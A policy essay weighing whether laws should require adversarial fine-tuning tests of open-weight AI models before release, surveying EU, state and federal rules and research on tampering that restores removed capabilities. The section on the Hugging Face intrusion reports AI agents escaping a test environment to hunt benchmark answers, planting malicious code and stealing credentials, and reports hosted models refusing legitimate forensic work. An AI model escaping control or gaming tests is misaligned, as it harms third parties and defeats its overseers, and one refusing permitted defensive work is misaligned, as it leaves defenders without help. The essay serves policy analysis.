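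If the risks are unacceptable, a signatory must take measures such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawal and recall do little once people have their own copies of the weights. Signatories must also revise an assessment that later evidence undermines. If an outside team fine-tuned a published model to a score well above the one its developer obtained, the developer would probably have to send the AI Office an updated report, but the copies already in circulation would not change.

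A signatory reports to the AI Office by the day its model goes on the market but does not need the Office's approval to release it. The report explains how the signatory elicited the model's capabilities and includes the relevant results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim report explains why the signatory went ahead with the release. Thousands of people could download an open-weight model before the Office learns how the signatory tested it.

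The public may learn much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can limit it to high-level descriptions and remove sensitive details. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss contains much more detail than such a summary must.

Signatories' duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when they publish the weights. The duty does not apply to models less capable than at least one existing open-weight model. This exemption covers only security measures, so developers must still evaluate those models.

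### Thresholds based on computing power

European and American rules both cover models based on how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps a processor performs). The table draws on the texts of the laws and on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Rule | Training computation | Other conditions |
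|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations | The AI Office can also designate models below this level |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Further duties for large developers |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost of at least $100 million |

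gpt-oss-120b would probably have fallen below all of these thresholds. OpenAI put its training at 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. Even if every processor had sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the total would be

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

or about three-quarters of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American ones. Real training runs are slower than the maximum, so the true figure is likely lower. A law that required adversarial fine-tuning but borrowed one of these thresholds could therefore have missed the model that made the test well known, unless a regulator had designated it.

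A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen more between the two levels. The real counts may be higher because developers often keep their training figures private.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

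*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. In that report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and apply safeguards.

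The law lets developers choose their assessment method. A company could meet the publication duty by reporting that it tested only the released version of an open-weight model. But large developers must follow the framework they publish. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because a large developer that included adversarial fine-tuning in its framework and then skipped the test before a release would break the law, while one that had never promised the test would not.

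SB 53 applies to some modified versions of models. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts. A developer must also issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of its own model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial.

SB 53 mostly does not cover versions of a model that other people make. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ threshold, which is far more than harmful fine-tuning takes. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the original developer has no liability under SB 53 for what happens downstream. The developer arguably must still assess the danger, because the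 definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm from "deployment", and harmful retraining is a foreseeable result of publishing weights. The duties to publish do not state this explicitly.

The definition also limits arguments from marginal risk. A developer may disregard information from its model if the information is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or website. The exception doesn't cover information available only from a rival's open-weight model. Much of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on comparisons with such models.

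### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The governor signed its final form on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its legislators also adopted California's statement of purpose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that the aim is more transparency and that safety depends partly on developers taking due care.

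As in California, developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Hosting a fine-tuned copy would therefore not give a site any duties under the Act.

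According to CSIS, drafts of both states' laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept such a requirement in SB 315, which it had recently approved when CSIS wrote. An outside evaluator might choose to fine-tune an open-weight model, but requiring independent evaluation does not by itself determine which tests the evaluator must run.

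### SB 1047, the closest precedent

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which addressed changes others might make to a model after training. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version counted a model as having a hazardous capability even if that capability "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts. Under that wording, a developer could not rely on a low score for the released version if experts could raise it by modifying the model.

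The later text required a written safety and security protocol. According to the blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the protocol had to include testing, done with reasonable care, for a risk of critical harm, and had to address the risks from post-training modifications and derivative models. Testing only the released version would not have addressed those last two risks.

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a developer's responsibility for derivatives would have extended, before 2027, to any copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a seven-figure budget. At two dollars an hour, $9.9 million buys about 5 million processor-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at the maximum speed assumed above, so that attacker's model would still have counted as a derivative.

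The California Legislature's *SB 1047* combined testing for later modification with a condition for release. It restricted making a covered model or a derivative available to the public, and according to the National Law Review, an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm would have ruled out commercial or public use. The bill did not explicitly require adversarial fine-tuning, and a developer might have tried to satisfy it with other evidence, such as results from similar models.

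Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, as quoted by CSIS, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection concerns the bill's scope and has little bearing on whether testing for modifications is worthwhile. The bill had also drawn heavy opposition from industry. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which did not include the duty to guard against misuse of derivatives.

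### Federal reviews and the White House Accord

At the federal level, testing and review before release are so far voluntary. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered compulsory review of the most capable models after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The executive order that followed in June only created a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before public release. However, the government can impose binding limits on access, as it did on 12 June with an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

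According to MacCarthy's opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), little is known about the review programme, but it "apparently excludes" open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The exact terms of the exclusion remain uncertain.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, the government could review a closed model but not its open-weight successor, which anyone could modify.

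The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. At least four of the six companies have published open-weight models. The reported commitments cover how companies organise and audit their safety work. They do not include adversarial fine-tuning tests, though the January standards could add them.

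CSIS found no federal law on frontier models in force by June 2026, and in August MacCarthy still described mandatory reviews as something for Congress to take up. The White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations to Congress favour a light national framework that would override state AI laws. A federal law like that could remove even the publication duties in SB 53 and RAISE. An earlier attempt in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years failed.

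### What developers do in practice

Because so little testing is required, how much is done depends on the developer. Paskov and colleagues' review of open-weight model families suggests that thorough testing is rare. The problem extends beyond open-weight models. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities connected with large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Some companies may test more than they report.

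The Chinese developer Z.AI also took voluntary precautions when it released its GLM-5.3 model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes a staged release prompted by concern about dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API, which lets customers use a model running on the developer's computers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

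Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still correct or withdraw the model. Samwald and colleagues list this approach, including holding back the weights at first, among possible safeguards in the EU Code. But people using a model through an API cannot edit its weights, so a developer would learn little from months of trouble-free API access about what they could do after downloading the model. To find out, the developer or a partner with full access has to attack the weights directly.

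Concordia AI and Z.AI call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", and want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states. They also recommend new tests whenever the mode of release changes, which would include a move from an API to published weights. However, their description of the GLM-5.3 release does not specify whether the safety evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. That description is also partly the developer's own account, and no regulator enforces the recommendations in their framework.

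## The case for making the test a condition of release

Supporters of stricter rules think voluntary recommendations leave too much to each developer's discretion. Their main argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so whatever a developer learns after release about the model's worst uses comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

That would justify careful testing of some kind. The case for fine-tuning tests in particular depends on what other tests miss, even those that measure what the model can do apart from its refusals, which are easily removed.

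### Why testing with prompts gives only a lower bound

A test that relies on prompts finds only the bad behaviour that the testers' prompts happen to trigger. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result in the test, and may be much worse. For an open-weight model there are two gaps:

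best prompt tested ≤ best possible prompt ≤ best possible combination of prompts and changes to the weights

The first gap exists because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) than particles in the known universe. The second gap exists because anyone who has the weights can change the model as well as prompt it.

The researchers' experiments show how wide the second gap can be. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology, to a small Llama-3 model. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25 per cent, the original model scored 70 per cent. The best unlearning method cut this to 26 per cent. The best prompt attack raised it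 only to 28 per cent, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack, however, raised it to 66 per cent.

Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 updates of the model's weights. Only one method kept the score below 50 per cent under every attack, but it impaired the model's fluency.

These attacks mostly recovered knowledge the model once had. They show less about how much a developer would discover by training a large model in new skills. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, specialist data added little.

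Che and colleagues compare their approach to structural engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to bear several times the expected load. In their tests, fine-tuning generally beat the prompt attacks, so they argue that it gives a cautious estimate of what new prompts might achieve. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the paper in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but they go too far in writing that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what outsiders could extract. A fine-tuning test measures the best attack the testers managed, so it also gives a lower bound, though usually a higher one than prompt attacks do.

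### From a necessary test to a compulsory one

Casper and colleagues conclude that developers and evaluators need to test open-weight models under tampering to assess their real-world risks. Tampering includes fine-tuning and other methods such as pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and merging one model with another. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to improve their results with superficial safeguards. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, an attacker may be able to break it in a few minutes for tens of dollars. Altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

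The paper covers technical safeguards and explicitly leaves governance aside. It argues that nobody can properly assess the risk without such tests, but it does not address whether the state should forbid releasing a model that hasn't been tested.

Supporters of a legal requirement can point to how few developers run the test voluntarily. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The American company Thinking Machines has since done so for its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, reports that it fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests and then repeated its tests for cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The modified models remained comparable to existing open-weight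 models. This attack was weaker than OpenAI's because it removed refusals but, as the company describes it, did not include training in dangerous fields.

Voluntary caution also does little good if competitors don't share it. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. They cite Anthropic's warning that its closed model Opus 4 might help people create biological and other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure those weapons risks, so the example shows inconsistent standards but does not prove that R1 was dangerous.

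Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that, without substantial progress on standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They also think testing could protect openness. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that a single misuse incident could discredit open models altogether.

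Adversarial fine-tuning responds directly to an objection that opponents of government review sometimes raise, that testing an open-weight model is pointless because attackers will strip out its safeguards anyway. The testers strip out the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do. MacCarthy illustrates the objection with a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The answer shows that the model was willing to help, but not that its instructions would have worked. MacCarthy also rejects the objection, but less directly, on the grounds that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too.

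### Zones and tiers

The test's result need not lead to a simple choice between publishing and withholding. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions that others strip of safeguards or fine-tune for harm.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can give access to vetted researchers, restrict downloads to approved uses, or offer the model through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
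- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a published model later turns out to belong here, only measures by hosting sites, defenders and others can reduce the harm.

The green zone is where adversarial fine-tuning matters most, because a developer can hardly judge a maliciously fine-tuned version that nobody has made.

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend making an overall judgement without scoring each factor. That may suit a voluntary framework, but in a law it would lead to disputes, since two careful reviewers could easily put the same model in different zones.

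Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system of tiers, in which developers can release a model more openly if they show that it is safer. Most models could remain fully open. If a model is above a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others might use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. They also want enforceable standards, with government AI safety institutes leading work on thresholds and test methods, but they do not specify a fine-tuning test.

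Z.AI helped write the Chinese framework's recommendation, and it would itself have to run the test. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese and names Z.AI's GLM 5.3 among them. Z.AI's involvement makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a way for closed-model companies to hold back their competitors. Still, Z.AI is only one developer, and it has endorsed a voluntary practice.

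The supporting documents also share contributors, so they are not fully independent of each other. Stephen Casper is the lead author of the March 2026 paper and a co-author of the tampering experiments, and Concordia AI and Z.AI thank him for his feedback. Several researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute worked on the March paper, and the institute had already called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases" in August 2025 (UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*).

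### The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

The idea is older than gpt-oss. The blog post *To open source or to not open source* summarises an earlier report that recommended considering how someone might fine-tune a model for misuse. OpenAI (2024) similarly wrote in a comment to the NTIA that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. OpenAI quoted this passage in the gpt-oss model card.

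In its 2024 comment, OpenAI supported the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach and did not call for a law. It expected risk assessments only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. It thought that cheaper models were much less likely to pose catastrophic risks, even with likely advances in fine-tuning, and that testing could take up a large part of a small project's budget. A legal threshold based on OpenAI's figure could have exempted gpt-oss-120b, whose training run probably cost only a few million dollars, though its full development presumably cost much more.

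By September 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules for AI models in general. It asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on business use would do little about cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory safety testing that covers cyber, biological and alignment risks, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China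 and action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Amodei disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He thinks testing should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. But a test that treats open and closed models identically cannot do this, because the same model would get the same score in either form. Testers have to change the weights to measure the extra risk of publishing them. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, and some people have accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

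In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill but had not published its full text. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, citing TechCrunch, writes that under the bill the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely thinks much will depend on the burden of proof and on what "imminent" means. Requiring the risk to be imminent could be a particular problem for open weights, because the danger may come from a version that someone creates a year after release.

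### Other proposals for binding rules

A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further than a power to seek a court order. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Releasing a covered model, including as open source, without complying would cost the developer at least $1 million a day. The department's testers would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks and exploits they expect from attackers. With access to the weights they could fine-tune a model, but that wording does not require it.

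In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

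*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, proposes giving AI companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

The table separates the kind of test each party wants from whether it wants a legal requirement.

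| Who | Test | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Fine-tuning and other tampering | Outside the paper's scope |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adversarial fine-tuning | Not requested |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Adversarial fine-tuning and other tampering | No, voluntary framework |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Feasible malicious changes, including fine-tuning | No, voluntary approach |
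| OpenAI, 2026 | Testing in general | Yes |
| Amodei for Anthropic | Testing in general | Yes |
| Özcan and colleagues | Risk assessment in general | Enforceable standards |
| 2025 bill in Congress | Adversarial testing in general | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Independent safety testing in general | Yes |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent risk evaluation in general | Only for companies that accept antitrust protection |

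None of these parties has clearly proposed a law that requires adversarial fine-tuning. Some ask specifically for the test but not for a law, and the others want a law but ask for testing in broader terms.

### The parts of a workable rule

Such a rule would need at least eight parts. The proposals already supply some of them.

| Part | What the proposals specify | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
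| Trigger: which models need the test | Models near the frontier (Concordia AI and Z.AI); very costly models (OpenAI, 2024); "sufficiently capable" models (Amodei) | A measurable line that would catch cheap but capable models |
| Assumed attacker | A well-resourced actor with means comparable to a developer's (Concordia AI and Z.AI) | A budget, a period of time and the data available |
| Domains | Cybersecurity and biology in most detailed proposals; Amodei adds alignment | Whether fine-tuning should cover every domain |
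| Minimum effort | More intensive evaluation for models closer to or beyond the closed frontier (Concordia AI and Z.AI) | Any minimum amount of computing, data or staff time |
| Pass mark | "Broadly acceptable" risk (Concordia AI and Z.AI); no imminent risk of mass harm (Anthropic's draft) | A score, or a way of turning scores into a decision |
| Tester | The Department of Energy (2025 bill); independent evaluators (Future of Life Institute) | Who is qualified to carry out the attack |
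| Publication | Documentation and evaluation data alongside the weights (Concordia AI and Z.AI) | How much of the attack to reveal |
| Consequence of failure | Suspended release (Concordia AI and Z.AI); a court order (Anthropic's draft) | What to do if a published model fails a later test |

The consequences are the easiest part of the law to write, because governments already know how to fine companies and block products. But the 2025 bill's daily penalty punishes a developer for not taking part, not for failing the test.

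The most serious gap is the lack of a minimum effort requirement, because without one a developer could pass by trying less hard to make its model dangerous. Suppose a rule forbids release if the fine-tuned model scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous skills. A developer that spends a day on the attack might reach 45 and pass, while one that spends a month on the same model might reach 62 and fail.

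Setting the minimum is also technically difficult. Casper and colleagues report that results vary with the fine-tuning data and with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Researchers measure the size of an attack in steps, tokens, computing power and other units, and have not agreed on a standard procedure. A law could set a budget in processor-hours, but two teams with the same budget could get very different results.

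## Two cases against: an unjustified burden, and false assurance

Defenders of open weights think a legal testing requirement would burden developers of useful models without evidence that those models add much risk. Sceptics of safety testing worry that a developer could pass the test and then release a dangerous model with legal approval.

### The demand for evidence

Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and IBM, published a letter defending open weights on 24 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft coordinated the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August. Google and OpenAI stayed out at first but later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and responded with Amodei's call for mandatory testing.

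The signatories argue that many firms can build rival products on the same published weights, and that customers who hold a copy cannot be locked into one supplier. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

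The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They take no position on mandatory testing, but say openness makes evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) possible. OpenAI signed about a year after fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm and two months before asking Congress for mandatory evaluations. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services for running open models, so they have a commercial interest, as Anthropic does on the other side.

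The US government took a similar position in 2024. NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring because it did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but it left open the possibility of restrictions later. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the harms restrictions might cause. They could slow research, including safety research, and push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. A poorly designed restriction could also fail to cover harmful models, because people make synthetic child sexual abuse images with models far smaller than those the government was worried about.

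Some commenters on NTIA's inquiry also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. Other lawyers disagree. A law that forbade publication until a model passed a test would be more directly open to this challenge than one that only required developers to report results.

NTIA's description of monitoring includes collecting evaluation and red-teaming results from developers. Requiring developers to fine-tune a model for harm and report the results to the government would fit that policy, but requiring them to withhold the model if the results are bad would be a restriction. NTIA's advice counts against such a restriction unless the evidence has changed since 2024. It has changed somewhat, because open-weight models are now much more capable and only months behind closed ones.

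Supporters of the test can answer that it produces the evidence the signatories ask for. A developer that fine-tunes both its own model and the best models already available to cause harm learns roughly how much risk the release would add. Waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting until someone has carried out an attack with weights that nobody can recall.

### Small developers and incumbents

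The burden would not fall equally. Axios reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, applies this argument to mandatory government tests before release. Its editors would welcome a standard set of benchmarks, but want the market to develop it. They think required tests would slow American developers relative to foreign ones and might help established companies block open-source rivals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's call for mandatory testing defensible in principle, but notes that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team.

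Adversarial fine-tuning makes this problem worse than ordinary testing does, because the cost depends on the attacker the developer has to imitate and hardly at all on the developer's size. If a rule required an attack with $1 million of computing, the test would add almost a quarter to the roughly $4.2 million that training gpt-oss-120b probably cost, but only a third of one per cent to the cost of a model developed for $300 million. A small developer would also need specialists in reinforcement learning, people who can judge answers about pathogens, and secure storage for a model it had deliberately made dangerous.

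Exempting small companies would reduce the burden, and state laws already do something similar. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) notes that New York and Massachusetts set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption based on revenue would let a small company publish a highly capable model untested, and a developer's revenue doesn't determine how useful its model is to an attacker. MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that a company should have to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level regardless of its business decision about whether to release the weights. On that view, a developer that cannot afford to test what its model could do should not publish it.

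The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring Chinese open-weight models, as well as domestic ones, to pass safety assessments before they can enter the American market. This would put pressure on companies that want American customers and reduce the disadvantage to American developers, but it would not stop anyone from downloading a model that failed from a site abroad.

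The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the decision to leave open-weight models out of the voluntary federal testing framework, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to trusted partners. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles, so putting both through one checkpoint would add paperwork without protecting the public equally. The life cycles do differ, but since nobody can recall published weights, that difference could just as well support a stricter check before release.

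### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Defenders of open weights gained a concrete example in July 2026, when an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. The agents hid malicious code in a dataset, took over a machine that processed it, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests, which contained real attack commands and could have come from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

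The models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

The programmer antirez takes the incident as a sign that open weights are the mildest AI risk, and expects the first serious accident inside a leading closed laboratory. MacCarthy accepts that some of the most disturbing incidents so far have involved closed models. Laws on closed models may also make defenders more dependent on open ones. disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, argues that a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives companies another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. It labels this an inference, since no state law orders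 companies to filter prompts and the filters are older than most of the bills.

The incident is good evidence that a capable open-weight model can help defenders when hosted models refuse. It is weaker evidence against a fine-tuning test, because nobody knows whether GLM-5.2 would have failed one. Providers of closed models could also give verified defenders a version with fewer filters, although independent researchers might find it hard to qualify. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack.

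One successful defence also does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

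### What a pass can establish

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee on 2 February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it is safe (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026, official transcript). He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

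Krueger was talking about superintelligent systems and wanted governments to slow or pause AI development. He was not commenting on gpt-oss or fine-tuning tests, but his reasoning also applies to such tests. A developer whose attack reaches the threshold has shown that the model can be made dangerous, but if the attack falls short, the developer has only a lower bound on how dangerous the model can be made.

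Two other witnesses at the hearing, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, wanted AI companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do. Tegmark also said that nobody currently knows how to give such guarantees for AI. If he is right, a law that demanded proof would amount to a ban, at least for powerful models. The drug comparison also fits open weights poorly, because a drug trial tests the same product that patients later take, and a regulator can withdraw a harmful drug.

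Anthropic ran into the limits of testing with its closed model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (February 2026), the company judged that the model was below its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers help to moderately resourced state programmes. It based this partly on a trial in which experts who used the model still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable. But it described the finding as less clear than it would like, and warned that clearly ruling out the threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under its current methods. One reason was its limited knowledge of the likely attackers, partly because it could not access the relevant information.

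The evidence on automated AI research was even thinner. Anthropic could have ruled out the next threshold without much debate if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain benchmark levels, but the model roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental set-up as with the standard one.

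### From a weak finding to permission

Anthropic's doubts had consequences under its own policy, because it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every leading model more capable than the previous one, to avoid relying on a difficult judgement about the threshold. It could also add safeguards to Opus 4.6 later. A developer with an equally uncertain result would lose that option by publishing the weights.

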